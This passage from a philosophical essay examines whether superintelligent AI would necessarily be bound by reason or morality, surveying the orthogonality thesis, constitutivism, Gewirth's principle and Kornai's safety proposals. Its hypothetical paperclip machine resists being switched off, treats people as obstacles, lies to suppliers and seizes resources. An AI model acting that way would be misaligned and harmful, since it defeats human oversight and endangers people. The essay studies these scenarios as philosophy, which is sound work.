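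Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows that programmers might specify one paperclip precisely, down to the alloy and the tolerances, and that a machine with that simple goal might still become superintelligent. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Learning that changes the goal

Totschnig argues that an agent's final goal is never as separate from its knowledge as Bostrom assumes. He thinks an agent's understanding of the world determines how it interprets its goal and whether it considers that goal valid. A machine that learns about the world may therefore change its final goal. He claims only that this is possible and doesn't suggest that anyone could build such a machine today.

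His point about meaning follows Petersen's questions about what counts as a paperclip. The point about validity is closer to what the inhumanists need. Dennis explains that, for Totschnig, goals get their authority from higher-ranking values. An agent that valued serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then switch to something more useful, but it would never question serving humanity. Dennis expects Totschnig to say that the highest value is still a fixed final goal, so the agent is not fully autonomous. Totschnig considers that higher values might be facts any superintelligence would discover, part of what intelligence is, or something the agent develops over time. The agent might also conclude that all values are arbitrary. Only the first two possibilities would give every reasoner the same reason to drop paperclips, and either would have to be shown to be true.

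If Totschnig is right, a machine that could reconsider making paperclips could also reconsider helping us. People would therefore have less to fear from a machine with a bad goal, but also less to hope for from one with a good goal. The Ethics Blog (2022) describes this hope as faith in an artificial god that would hear our prayers and find ever smarter ways to help.

Taylor's argument in *the obliqueness thesis* applies even to goals that someone has written out in full. If an agent replaces the theory of what exists in which its designers stated the goal, it has to translate:

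Value of a situation described in the new theory = value, by the old goal, of the old-theory situation that it translates into

Suppose the designers defined a paperclip as a solid piece of steel of a certain shape. The machine then learns that steel is mostly empty space, and that "solid" is a rough word for how atoms resist being pushed together. It could count as a paperclip any arrangement of particles that resists in the same way, or require iron atoms, or accept a sufficiently detailed simulation. The original definition may not settle which is right. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for choosing how to restate a goal in new terms. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new picture of what exists, but he treats this as preserving the old goal. Taylor doubts that agents can always do this without distorting the goal.

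She gives two further reasons to expect values to shift. One is that thinking tends to reveal that things people had valued differently are alike in every way that seems to matter. For example, someone may believe that being the same person means keeping the same atoms, and then come to think that this distinguishes between identical arrangements. It is hard to describe this change as learning a new fact while keeping exactly the same values.

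Her other reason comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing collection of programs bet on the statements, and the odds serve as the system's beliefs. Even for statements that can never be proved or disproved, the system's opinions tend to change over time, as it makes them more consistent with its other opinions. Taylor suggests that an agent's values could also change with reflection, rather than staying fixed as final goals are supposed to, but not all end up in the same place.

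Her rough guess is that values and intelligence are only three degrees apart, or nearly parallel, though she says it's unclear what that figure measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied in a comment that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours.

Taylor's argument is a serious problem for the view that a goal is a sentence a machine could keep unchanged while all its other beliefs changed. But it supports the inhumanists less than it seems to, because the machine changes its goal when the old wording no longer fits the world, not because it has found that paperclips are a poor goal. If several translations were possible, the machine might choose the simplest or the easiest to satisfy. It might also ask what paperclips were for, as an inhumanist would hope, but needing a translation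 does not force it to ask.

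## Whether intelligence requires sapience

A non-sapient machine could ignore every demand for reasons without failing at anything. The inhumanists therefore need premise 1, that full general intelligence requires sapience, to show that no such machine could be intelligent enough to matter to their argument. Two philosophers who are not inhumanists have argued for a similar claim.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

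In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they say rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such an AI might have goals that are fatal to us.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they think each is true only with its own meaning of "intelligence". People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine a mind like a human one, only much better at nearly everything. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis uses Bostrom's narrower sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. General intelligence presumably includes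 the instrumental kind, but then orthogonality holds only for that part of it.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose that meaning is general intelligence. A person raised to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing, and stop. A mind that surpassed us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so anyone who thinks it could keep any goal at all has to explain what would prevent it from reconsidering.

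Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it starts to consider electricity supplies and its opponents' weaknesses. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the "frame" of the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To endanger humanity, a machine would need the general's ability. But if it can realise that being turned off would stop it from winning at Go, they ask, why could it not also realise that some things are more important than Go?

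The distinction they object to is less arbitrary than it looks. Being turned off affects the machine's chances of winning, while the value of keeping a promise affects them only if the machine needs somebody's trust. A machine that judges every thought by its relevance to Go could think about the whole world and never have a reason to ask whether Go matters. The general is still choosing means when she gives up a hill, a battle or her entire plan to win the war. She would be questioning her goal only if she asked whether her country should be fighting.

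Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument in a similar way. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental and uses that meaning in both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. He thinks that how often it would do so is an open question and may depend on its design.

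An agent that reasons only about means would rarely change its goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had. Häggström gives an exception. A more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and gives up its goal, so even here it reasons only about means.

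Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe this. He says the same of the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. To a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means winning more games, so the claim is false if the machine would win equally many either way.

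That answer is too quick, because a machine that uses "better" in this way isn't disagreeing with people who say that promises matter, and a superintelligence would understand what those people mean. Häggström's other answer is stronger. Suppose we say that killing everyone is bad because it would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could agree that it would and still ask why it should care.

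He accepts that this answer would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and, having learned them, would be compelled to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, since describing a superintelligence with a stable goal of making paperclips already assumes that the combination is false.

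Häggström's reply answers the charge of equivocation. Instrumental intelligence can be broad enough to endanger people, and Müller and Cannon themselves grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible and that a badly designed one could do enormous damage. The inhumanists would be less willing to grant this, since they can say that the skill Häggström describes is so broad that only a sapient being could have it.

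### What self-improvement requires

In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani argues that people who predict superintelligence assume what they need to explain. They describe a machine that seeks goals, values some outcomes above others and improves itself, as if enough computing power would produce these abilities. He thinks each depends on self-knowledge. To pursue a goal as its own, the machine needs some conception of itself and of what it is committed to. To value something, it must be able to distinguish what is worth having from what it happens to seek. To improve itself, it must judge that its new version is better and not just different.

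Self-knowledge of this kind requires concepts, concepts require a language, and a language requires other speakers who can object. The examples of the child with the tomato and the automaton that cannot correct itself on its own illustrate these further steps. If all the steps hold, a machine would have to be sapient before it could become superintelligent.

Negarestani is right that improvement requires a standard. In Triple Ampersand, he accuses Land of treating intelligence as a quantity of operational capability and counting any increase as an improvement. He argues that if nobody can say what makes a change an improvement, people can only obey the verdict that it is one.

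But a program can apply a standard that it could never defend. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Imagine a much cruder program that makes a random change to a copy of itself, plays the copy a thousand times and keeps whichever version wins more games. After millions of rounds it might beat every human player. It would have no conception of itself, and nobody would have objected to anything it did. An inhumanist may say that the standard of winning belongs to the programmers, and that only they can call the result an improvement. That seems fair, but it wouldn't make the program any easier to beat.

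A machine that acted in the wider world would need more than this. It would have to predict what a change to its own workings would do, so it would need some model of them. Negarestani's recent work suggests that this model could be quite modest. *The Superdark Factory* proposes an organisation whose architect sets the starting conditions and then lets it develop beyond anything the architect could describe. The proposal argues that no part of the factory should be able to build a working model of the whole, and that something outside the factory must therefore give it its identity. In his reply, *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, October 2026), Negarestani argues that an organisation without a complete description of itself may still have partial models that are good enough for local revisions.

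This is a sensible correction, and it weakens the argument of his own book. A partial model could be a list of the parts of a program that slow it down most, which a machine could compile by timing itself, without having concepts it could defend or anyone to talk to.

In the same essay, Negarestani concedes that AI systems can grow more powerful without sapience. He also accepts that a system can "act and reconfigure itself" without answering to reasons. His account of agency is still demanding. An intelligence exercises agency to the extent that it can work out which of its inherited arrangements are accidental and which ones something else depends on, and can then change the accidental ones without damaging what depends on the rest. But if systems can reconfigure themselves and become more powerful without being sapient, he can't also use self-improvement to show that every powerful machine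 must be sapient.

### Induction

Negarestani also argues against the idea that intelligence is only induction, which means finding patterns in past observations and projecting them into the future. AIXI plans as well as predicts, but it learns about its world only by induction.

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows what is wrong with the idea. Every emerald examined so far has been green. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not first examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has therefore also been grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that the first emerald examined in 2050 will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

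Whether "green" is a simpler word than "grue" depends on the language we start with. Suppose some people grow up with "grue", which means green if first examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and "bleen", which means blue if first examined before 2050 and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise". The observations don't settle which words to use. Negarestani concludes that a mind can't learn anything by induction without concepts and ways to criticise and revise them.

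AIXI has the same problem in a different form, because its measure of simplicity depends on the choice of reference computer. Its defenders can answer that this choice matters less as evidence comes in. If a computable process generates the observations, an ideal predictor of this sort makes only a limited total error, whichever reference computer it started with. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every predictor a computer can run fails on some series that follows a definite rule. For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, another program can generate a series in which each digit is the opposite of the one predicted. The first program then gets every digit wrong, even though the series follows a rule.

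A learner needs some preference among patterns before it sees any data, and no practical learner can master every pattern, but neither point shows that a learner needs sapience. A rat that feels ill some time after a meal tends to avoid the taste of the food, but not the light that was on while it ate. Natural selection gave rats this preference without giving them any concepts they could defend. Engineers can also build preferences into a learning program. Sapient beings may be better at noticing that their concepts have failed, but a program could also change its methods when its predictions were wrong.

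### Winning the word

In an essay for e-flux, Negarestani describes general AI as a machine with at least "the complete package of human cognitive abilities", which he says includes reasoning, deliberation and the ability to form beliefs that don't depend on current perception. Given that definition and his account of reasoning, premise 1 is true, but it doesn't cover machines that lack part of the package. Such a machine might still be a better chemist, strategist and salesman than anyone alive.

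Negarestani has a political reason to care which machines people call intelligent. In Triple Ampersand, he writes that calling a machine superintelligent when it cannot bind itself by norms is "coronation without jurisdiction". People tend to defer to whatever they think is wiser than they are, and he wants anything that claims authority over them to remain open to challenge and correction, though he doesn't require its every step to be transparent in advance. This is good advice about what to obey, but a machine could dismantle a city for its steel without having any authority over people.

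Premise 1 limits what machines can do only if some task important to gaining or using power is impossible for any system that can't give and ask for reasons.

### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics once looked like a good candidate for a task that requires sapience, because a mathematician has to justify every step, recognise when an approach is hopeless and sometimes invent a new one. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026).

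The long-standing Jacobian conjecture concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another such transformation. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

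These results pose a dilemma for the inhumanists. If the systems reason in the sense that sapience requires, premise 1 survives, but companies are already training, copying and selling sapient beings. Negarestani accepts that people would have no right to dominate such machines or treat them as tools. People could also test the rest of the inhumanist argument by observing whether these machines follow the norms they recognise.

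If the systems don't reason in this sense, then some of the most difficult intellectual work doesn't require such reasoning. Running a steel mill or planning a coup would probably not require it either.

Wolfendale denies that language models reason, which commits him to this second possibility, although in Aeon he writes of "glimmers of a soul" in them. He compares them to trained parrots. A parrot can repeat a theorem it has heard, but no trainer had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture to teach a language model. Wolfendale could answer that a process can produce something new without reasoning, as natural selection produced the eye. This reply defends his view of language models well, but it counts against premise 1 because it shows how much can be invented without reasoning.

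Another possible answer is that the reasoning belongs to a larger practice that includes people. Mathematicians posed the conjectures, wrote the proofs from which the models learned and checked the results. On this view, a model contributes to mathematics somewhat as a telescope contributes to astronomy. This is partly true, although models, unlike telescopes, find proofs. But a paperclip machine could also rely on human work, learning chemistry from textbooks without joining the community that wrote them.

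The inhumanists' best answer is that mathematics, like Go, has strict rules for what counts as success, and a system that meets them need not decide which problems are worth solving. Full general intelligence would also have to cope with situations where nobody has specified what counts as success. An ambassador who arrives in a country just after a coup, for instance, has to work out what to aim for as well as how to achieve it.

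That is a real difference, and two results in mathematics can't show that a machine without sapience would handle it. But the ambassador can choose new aims for her embassy and still take her country's interests for granted, much as the general can redefine her problem without questioning the war. To defend premise 1, the inhumanists would have to show that no agent could be good at choosing intermediate aims without being able to question final ones. They have given reasons to think that people learn these abilities together, but not that every possible machine would need both.

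### Minds that share no reasons with us

The British philosopher David Roden objects on different grounds. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he argues that technology might give rise to beings that live independently of human society, and that we do not yet know enough to say how much like us they would be. The inhumanists expect any advanced mind to share at least the general form of human reasoning, with its claims, inferences and commitments, but Roden thinks nobody can know this in advance.

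One of his examples is a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change any part of its own workings. People make sense of one another by assuming fairly stable beliefs and desires. If a friend says she wants to be a doctor, we expect her to still want it next week. A hyperplastic agent might find it useless to describe itself in terms of beliefs and desires, because it could rewrite any internal state they referred to. It would then understand and control itself in some other way, and might not have anything like promises to keep or claims to withdraw.

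Negarestani answers that we need some criterion for calling Roden's beings intelligent, and that we can get one only from our own understanding of what thinking is. If the beings have nothing in common with thinkers as we understand them, we learn no more by calling them intelligent than by calling them magical. If they have something in common with us, such as drawing conclusions from evidence, we can ask whether they draw them correctly.

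In a review of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Moynihan mocks people who expect superintelligences to cancel every human standard. He compares them to Mr Mystic, a character in Thomas Love Peacock's 1817 novel *Melincourt* who represents a fashion for obscure philosophy. The comparison is fair to writers who treat obscurity as a sign of depth, but less fair to Roden, who is making a claim about how little we know.

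Negarestani's answer is persuasive as an account of what we could justifiably say about alien minds. But something can harm us long before we understand it. Irish farmers in 1845 watched their potatoes rot without knowing that a microorganism was responsible. A hyperplastic agent could likewise rearrange a continent while nobody could say what it believed, or whether "believe" was the right word. Negarestani might refuse to call it a mind, but that would not make it less dangerous.

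Roden's agent would not be a clear example of orthogonality either. The thesis is about combinations of intelligence and final goals, and an agent with no states stable enough to count as beliefs might also have none stable enough to count as a final goal, such as making paperclips.

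## Whether an agent can opt out of the norms of agency

The inhumanists need norms that apply to every reasoner, whatever it wants. Some philosophers who are not inhumanists claim to find such norms in what it takes to be an agent. This approach is called constitutivism, and its proponents usually illustrate it with chess.

Playing chess involves aiming at checkmate, so a chess player needs no further reason to prefer moves that lead to it. If she leaves her king exposed, she is playing badly. That criticism doesn't apply to a man who moves the pieces around to make pretty patterns and doesn't care about checkmate, because he isn't playing chess.

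Constitutivists think that agency comes with an aim. Silverstein (2015) explains the appeal of this view in *The Shmagency Question*. We can ask why we should follow any norm, and the answer usually appeals to another norm, which invites the same question. If some norm came with being an agent, the questions could stop there. According to Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, constitutivists have to show both that norms of rationality or morality follow from the nature of agency and that nobody can decline to be an agent as they might decline a game of chess.

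If these arguments succeed, a paperclip machine that is an agent is bound by the norms of agency even if its only goal is to make paperclips. But the machine might not be an agent, in which case the norms would not apply to it.

### Three versions

Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, which means making oneself a single agent out of many impulses. Her argument goes roughly like this:

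1. A person has many impulses and can step back from any of them to ask whether to act on it.
2. If the strongest impulse simply wins, something has happened inside her, but she has not done anything.
3. For a movement to be her own action, she has to act on a principle that she can endorse.
4. A principle covers other occasions as well as this one. Without it she would be only a series of impulses.
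5. In endorsing principles she treats her own power to choose as valuable, and she has to value the same power in other people.

The last step, which leads to morality, is the most disputed. Gibbard's coherent Caligula seems to satisfy the first four steps while torturing people on principle. A machine that only scores its options by expected paperclips may not satisfy even the first, since it has no competing impulses and never reflects on its goal. Korsgaard could say that it does not act, in her sense of the word.

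J. David Velleman starts from a more modest aim, self-understanding. People want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do things they can explain to themselves. A woman who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she went there, for example, will usually stop until she remembers. Clark, discussing Velleman, explains that a reason for an action is something that indicates what it would make sense to do. On this view, if someone had no interest in making sense to himself, his movements would not count as actions, so he would not be acting badly.

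The aim of self-understanding places few limits on what people do. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, notes that a norm of self-understanding need not lead to a life we would recognise as moral. A reflective paperclip machine could understand itself very well, because it would know that it buys steel to make the paperclips it wants.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from still less. His argument, which he published in 1978, runs roughly as follows:

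1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods for me.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. My ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent with purposes has the same ground.
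7. Every such agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as their own, and he held that anyone who denies it contradicts themselves.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the hardest to defend. A chess player may need her queen to win, but she doesn't claim a right to it or accuse her opponent of wronging her when he takes it. Gewirth answers that if I don't claim the right, I accept that others may take away my freedom, which contradicts my view that I must have it. But I can accept that no norm forbids others to interfere with me and still do everything I can to stop them. A paperclip machine could guard its factories in the same way. It would need its freedom as much as Gewirth says agents do, and it would treat people who tried to switch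 it off as obstacles, without thinking that they were doing anything wrong.

### Kornai's proof against bad machines

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied Gewirth's argument to artificial general intelligence. He wanted a limit on what machines would do that held whatever their utility functions were, and he took mathematics as his model. No machine can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, however clever it is, whatever its goals are and however it rewrites its own code. Kornai hoped that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle would bind rational machines just as firmly. If the argument proved free of errors, he wrote, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for machines that could reason well enough to understand it.

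Kornai knew that many philosophers rejected the argument. Bond objected that it turned wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replied that this was the point, because it meant that more competent machines would restrain less competent ones.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They found and fixed some minor problems. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) adds that the steps of the checked proof correspond directly to Gewirth's own. This is good evidence that the repaired argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts its premises and definitions has to accept its conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller expressly do not defend the theory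 itself. Someone who doubts that needing freedom means claiming a right to it can still reject whichever premise or definition connects the two.

Even a sound proof would not restrain a machine as Kornai's comparison suggests. Squaring the circle is impossible, but a machine could still kill people even if the proof showed that it was contradicting itself by doing so. Kornai acknowledges this difficulty. He calls the pain of contradiction relatively mild, since people live with contradictions all the time, and he quotes Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being irrational can skip away happily with his old belief.

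Kornai's solution is to look for a further theorem, that any system of logic able to prove more than a given one must also prove Gewirth's principle. The machines that were best at reasoning would then all accept the principle, and he expects this to give them an evolutionary advantage over the rest. But a machine could prove the principle without acting on it. Kornai would also need the best reasoners to be strong enough to control the others.

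A machine that accepted the principle would also have to recognise people as agents. Kornai points out that people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and he asks what would stop a machine from doing this to all of us.

The paperclip machine may not be an agent in Kornai's sense either. He says that Gewirth's argument applies only to agents, not to instruments, which go through the same steps without having chosen their goals voluntarily. A machine whose goal an engineer typed in looks like an instrument. Elsewhere Kornai uses a much weaker standard, under which any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which more than one next step is possible, has the essential features of agency. The paperclip machine could easily meet that standard, but it is then hard to see why it would have to claim any rights.

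Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) return to the plan in *Safety without alignment*, arguing that a machine's safety should depend on its rationality, because its alignment with human values may fade as it develops while its rationality can only increase. They consider systems that combine a theorem prover with trained components that behave more like drives. They leave open Hume's question of whether reason or the passions should be in charge, and propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the system can only prove theorems. If the drives were in charge, the system could know Gewirth's principle without acting on it.

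### The sceptic who has to argue

The inhumanists make a related argument that anyone who argues against reason relies on reason to do so. Le reports that Negarestani, in *Intelligence and Spirit*, describes a "greedy sceptic" who says that nobody knows anything while confidently setting out a theory of how things are. Negarestani makes the same complaint about people who say that all reasoning is merely an effect of social power. If they are right, their own argument is merely an effect of power too, and it gives nobody a reason to agree with them.

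The argument works well against people who try to persuade others that no conclusion is better supported than any other. It is weaker against a sceptic who only borrows our standards to show that they lead to problems. A mathematician can assume that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't one, without refuting herself. Bakker could likewise use his opponents' own standards of evidence to argue that norms are an illusion. If he were right about the evidence, his opponents would have a problem even if he had no consistent position of his own.

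It also shows more about argument than about goals. Someone who argues that nobody should care about fairness relies on logic, but not on fairness. A machine that argued for making paperclips would have to accept norms of argument, but it could accept them and still want paperclips.

The argument doesn't apply to a machine that only acts. The machine at the steel mill orders iron ore, heats it and bends the wire without asserting that paperclips are worth making. It might have to talk to its suppliers, and on Brandom's account what it told them would commit it to something, so they could fairly accuse it of lying. But a burglar who says he has come to read the gas meter contradicts only his cover story when he takes the silver. Likewise, the machine could lie to its suppliers without contradicting its goal.

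According to Le, Negarestani thinks that if machines can draw complex practical inferences, use concepts and act autonomously, their ideals will be "susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Le takes this to mean that we need not fear a malevolent machine of this kind. The self-refutation argument doesn't justify this much confidence, because it applies to a machine only while the machine is arguing.

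### The shmagent

In 2006, David Enoch raised the best-known objection to constitutivism, and it applies to every version of the view. He grants that agency has a constitutive aim and that norms follow from it, but denies that this gives anyone a reason to care about those norms.

Suppose a woman is playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct chess move, but she ought to get out. The correct move matters to her only if she has a reason to play chess, and the rules of chess don't supply one. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter to us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that constitutivists would need some other norm to show that we have one.

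He illustrates this with a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. Its "shmactions" are likewise very similar to actions. When Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it cannot really act unless it aims to constitute itself, it replies, in the speech Ferrero quotes, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is perfectly happy as it is and asks why it should be an agent instead.

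Constitutivists can't answer the shmagency objection by finding a wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents. Ferrero calls this activity "uberagency" and points out that we could imagine someone indifferent to its standards too, and so on for ever.

The paperclip machine is a good candidate for a shmagent. It plans, trades and builds much as an agent would, but it doesn't try to become a unified self or to make sense. Unlike Enoch's character, it never asks why it should be an agent.

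### Asking from the inside

Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess because it is inescapable in two respects. First, it has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since anyone who plays chess or runs a bank is also exercising agency. Even someone who gives up every other activity to think about what to do with her life is exercising it. Second, it is closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether to continue, but nobody can put agency aside to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons for doing something is itself an exercise of agency.

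People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, and they can do so on purpose. But a man wondering whether to kill himself is still looking for a good enough reason, and if he decides to do it, he still has to take the necessary means. Likewise, a shmagent that sincerely demands a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do, while one that is indifferent to reasons isn't demanding anything. Ferrero compares the indifferent shmagent to a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra".

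Enoch anticipated part of this reply, suggesting that someone who couldn't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers with the case of a woman who moves chess pieces because someone is holding a gun to her head. She is only pretending to play chess, but she pretends for a reason, and acting for a reason is already agency, so nobody can pretend to be an agent in this way without being one.

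This is a strong reply to anyone who asks Enoch's question in earnest. Ferrero admits that it disarms the sceptic without refuting him, and he accepts that beings with no concern for reasons exist. He says they pose no challenge to constitutivism because they can't raise objections. But they are a problem for the inhumanists, who want to rule out a powerful machine that ignores reasons, whether or not it objects to anything.

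Ferrero also thinks that such beings would resemble agents for long stretches only in extraordinary circumstances, and that we have no basis for expecting the resemblance to be more than an accident. An optimiser gives us such a basis, because the methods that work for an agent also work for it. Anyone who wants steel has to mine the ore before smelting it, so a machine that chooses actions by their predicted results will often do what a sensible person would do in its place.

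### Enoch's answer

In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) objects that this reply treats the sceptic as an opponent in a debate. He thinks the sceptic is only a way of presenting a problem that we have anyway. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing philosophy papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be inconsistent, but people who write philosophy papers still have to deal with her argument. Likewise, even if nobody can consistently speak for the shmagent, we may still want to know what justifies the norms of agency.

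He also denies that being unable to avoid something justifies it. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who thinks patriotism is morally unjustified but can't stop caring about the national anthem and the local sports team. He can still ask whether he should care, and he answers that he shouldn't.

The second point is convincing. If we were all unable to stop seeking revenge, that would not make revenge a good idea. The first point is right but limited. The philosopher in his example has an argument against writing papers, whereas the shmagent has no argument against being an agent, so the point shows only that constitutivists have not yet given a reason to be one.

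Silverstein thinks constitutivists don't need to rely on inescapability, and he agrees with Enoch that they shouldn't, because agency is easy to escape. He can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make it a prison. Similarly, an agent has to act in order to stop being an agent on purpose, but that doesn't make agency inescapable.

He borrows from Velleman a distinction between two questions that "Why be an agent?" can express. One is whether to remain an agent. People face this question whenever they consider taking a nap or a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may face it when deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade. The norms of agency can settle it, sometimes in favour of stopping. If action aims at pleasure, for example, this norm might give someone a reason to stop pursuing pleasure for a while, since people who pursue it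 too deliberately often get less of it. A norm keeps its authority even if following it sometimes puts people in a situation where it no longer applies.

The question might instead be whether a being that is not an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this makes no sense, because reasons for action exist only for beings that can act for reasons, and a shmagent can't. Inventing the word "raction" for whatever rocks do would not show that rocks have reasons for raction. Chess is different, because someone who stops playing chess still has reasons to do other things.

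According to Silverstein, Enoch sometimes seems to think that a being can have reasons even if it can't reason its way to acting on them. This is not absurd, since many people would say that a man asleep in a burning house has a reason to wake up, although he can't wake up for that reason. Silverstein would say only that it would be better for the man if he woke. Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "reason".

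Enoch also allows that constitutivists could explain reasons instead by showing that a reason for action simply is a consideration suitably related to the aim of action, as water is H2O. Silverstein says that this is what they are trying to show. Paakkunainen likewise argues that the nature of agency could in principle give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no further reason to be an agent. These replies defeat Enoch's claim that constitutivism could never work, but constitutivists must still show that the proposed identity is true.

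The replies are less useful to the inhumanists. Silverstein says that squirrels do all sorts of things but have no reasons to do any of them, because they don't act for reasons. An optimiser that never considers reasons is in the same position, so it makes no sense to say that it has a reason to give up making paperclips. An inhumanist can reply that, on this view, it has no reason to make them either. That is true, but it can keep making them without one.

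### From coherence to respect

Some machines might ask for and give reasons, which would make them agents by any of these accounts. The demands that the norms of agency would place on them depend on how much those norms contain.

The least disputed norms are consistency and means-ends coherence, which requires an agent either to take the necessary means to its ends or to give up those ends. A paperclip machine would follow both norms better than most people do. If it said it wanted paperclips but never tried to get steel, we would doubt that it wanted paperclips.

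Ferrero defends constitutivism using only a very general concept of agency, the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to ask for and give them. He admits that this concept may be too thin to support substantive norms, and he leaves deriving them to richer theories such as Korsgaard's. But a richer theory is easier to opt out of. Hardly anyone who argues can opt out of agency if it means only weighing reasons, but the coherent Caligula then fully qualifies as an agent. If being an agent includes respecting other people, Caligula is not an agent, and he can reply that he would rather be a shmagent. He can reason, unlike the shmagent that Silverstein calls unintelligible, so constitutivists can't dismiss his challenge in the same way.

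An argument showing that agents must respect one another would matter a great deal. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivisim Support?* (2016) sets aside whether constitutivism is true and examines a version that would require agents not to interfere with other agents' use of their rational capacities, and to help others to have such capacities. It argues that not interfering is the more important requirement. A machine bound by it would have a strong reason not to kill people for raw materials, and Wolfendale's duty to promote freedom would have a similar effect. Gewirth's principle would also rule out such killing. Kornai summarizes that principle as doing no harm, and accepts that it would not protect everything people value.

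But each of these arguments needs a disputed step to reach respect for others. Gewirth moves from needing freedom to claiming a right to it, and Korsgaard moves from valuing one's own power to choose to valuing everyone's. The inhumanists could try to derive respect more directly from the practice of giving and asking for reasons, since taking part in it requires treating others as able to object. This would require a machine to listen to people while reasoning with them, but not obviously to spare them afterwards, just as a judge who has to hear the defendant may still sentence him to death.

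## Recognising a norm and being moved by it

Suppose the inhumanists could prove that every reasoner ought to respect other reasoners. A machine might check the proof, find no mistake and carry on as before. Premise 4, that a reasoner who recognises a commitment is moved by it, rules this out.

The same question arises about people. Suppose Ruth has promised to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday. When Saturday comes, she lies in bed. She has no excuse and accepts that she owes Tom her help, but she feels no motivation at all to get up. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be in this state and, if so, whether they would be irrational.

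### Knowing, accepting and being moved

The norm of keeping promises applied to Ruth once she gave Tom her word. It would still apply if she had forgotten about Saturday, and Tom could fairly complain.

To know the norm, Ruth has to remember her promise and understand what promises require. A con man also understands what promises require, since he makes his living from people who keep their word, but he doesn't think the norm binds him.

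To accept the norm, Ruth has to count it as binding on herself. She does, since she would admit to Tom that she was in the wrong and wouldn't claim that only other people have to keep their promises.

The norm moves Ruth if accepting it gives her some inclination to go, even if she doesn't go. If she felt some inclination to go out of duty but stayed in bed because it was warm, the norm would still have moved her, though not enough to make her go.

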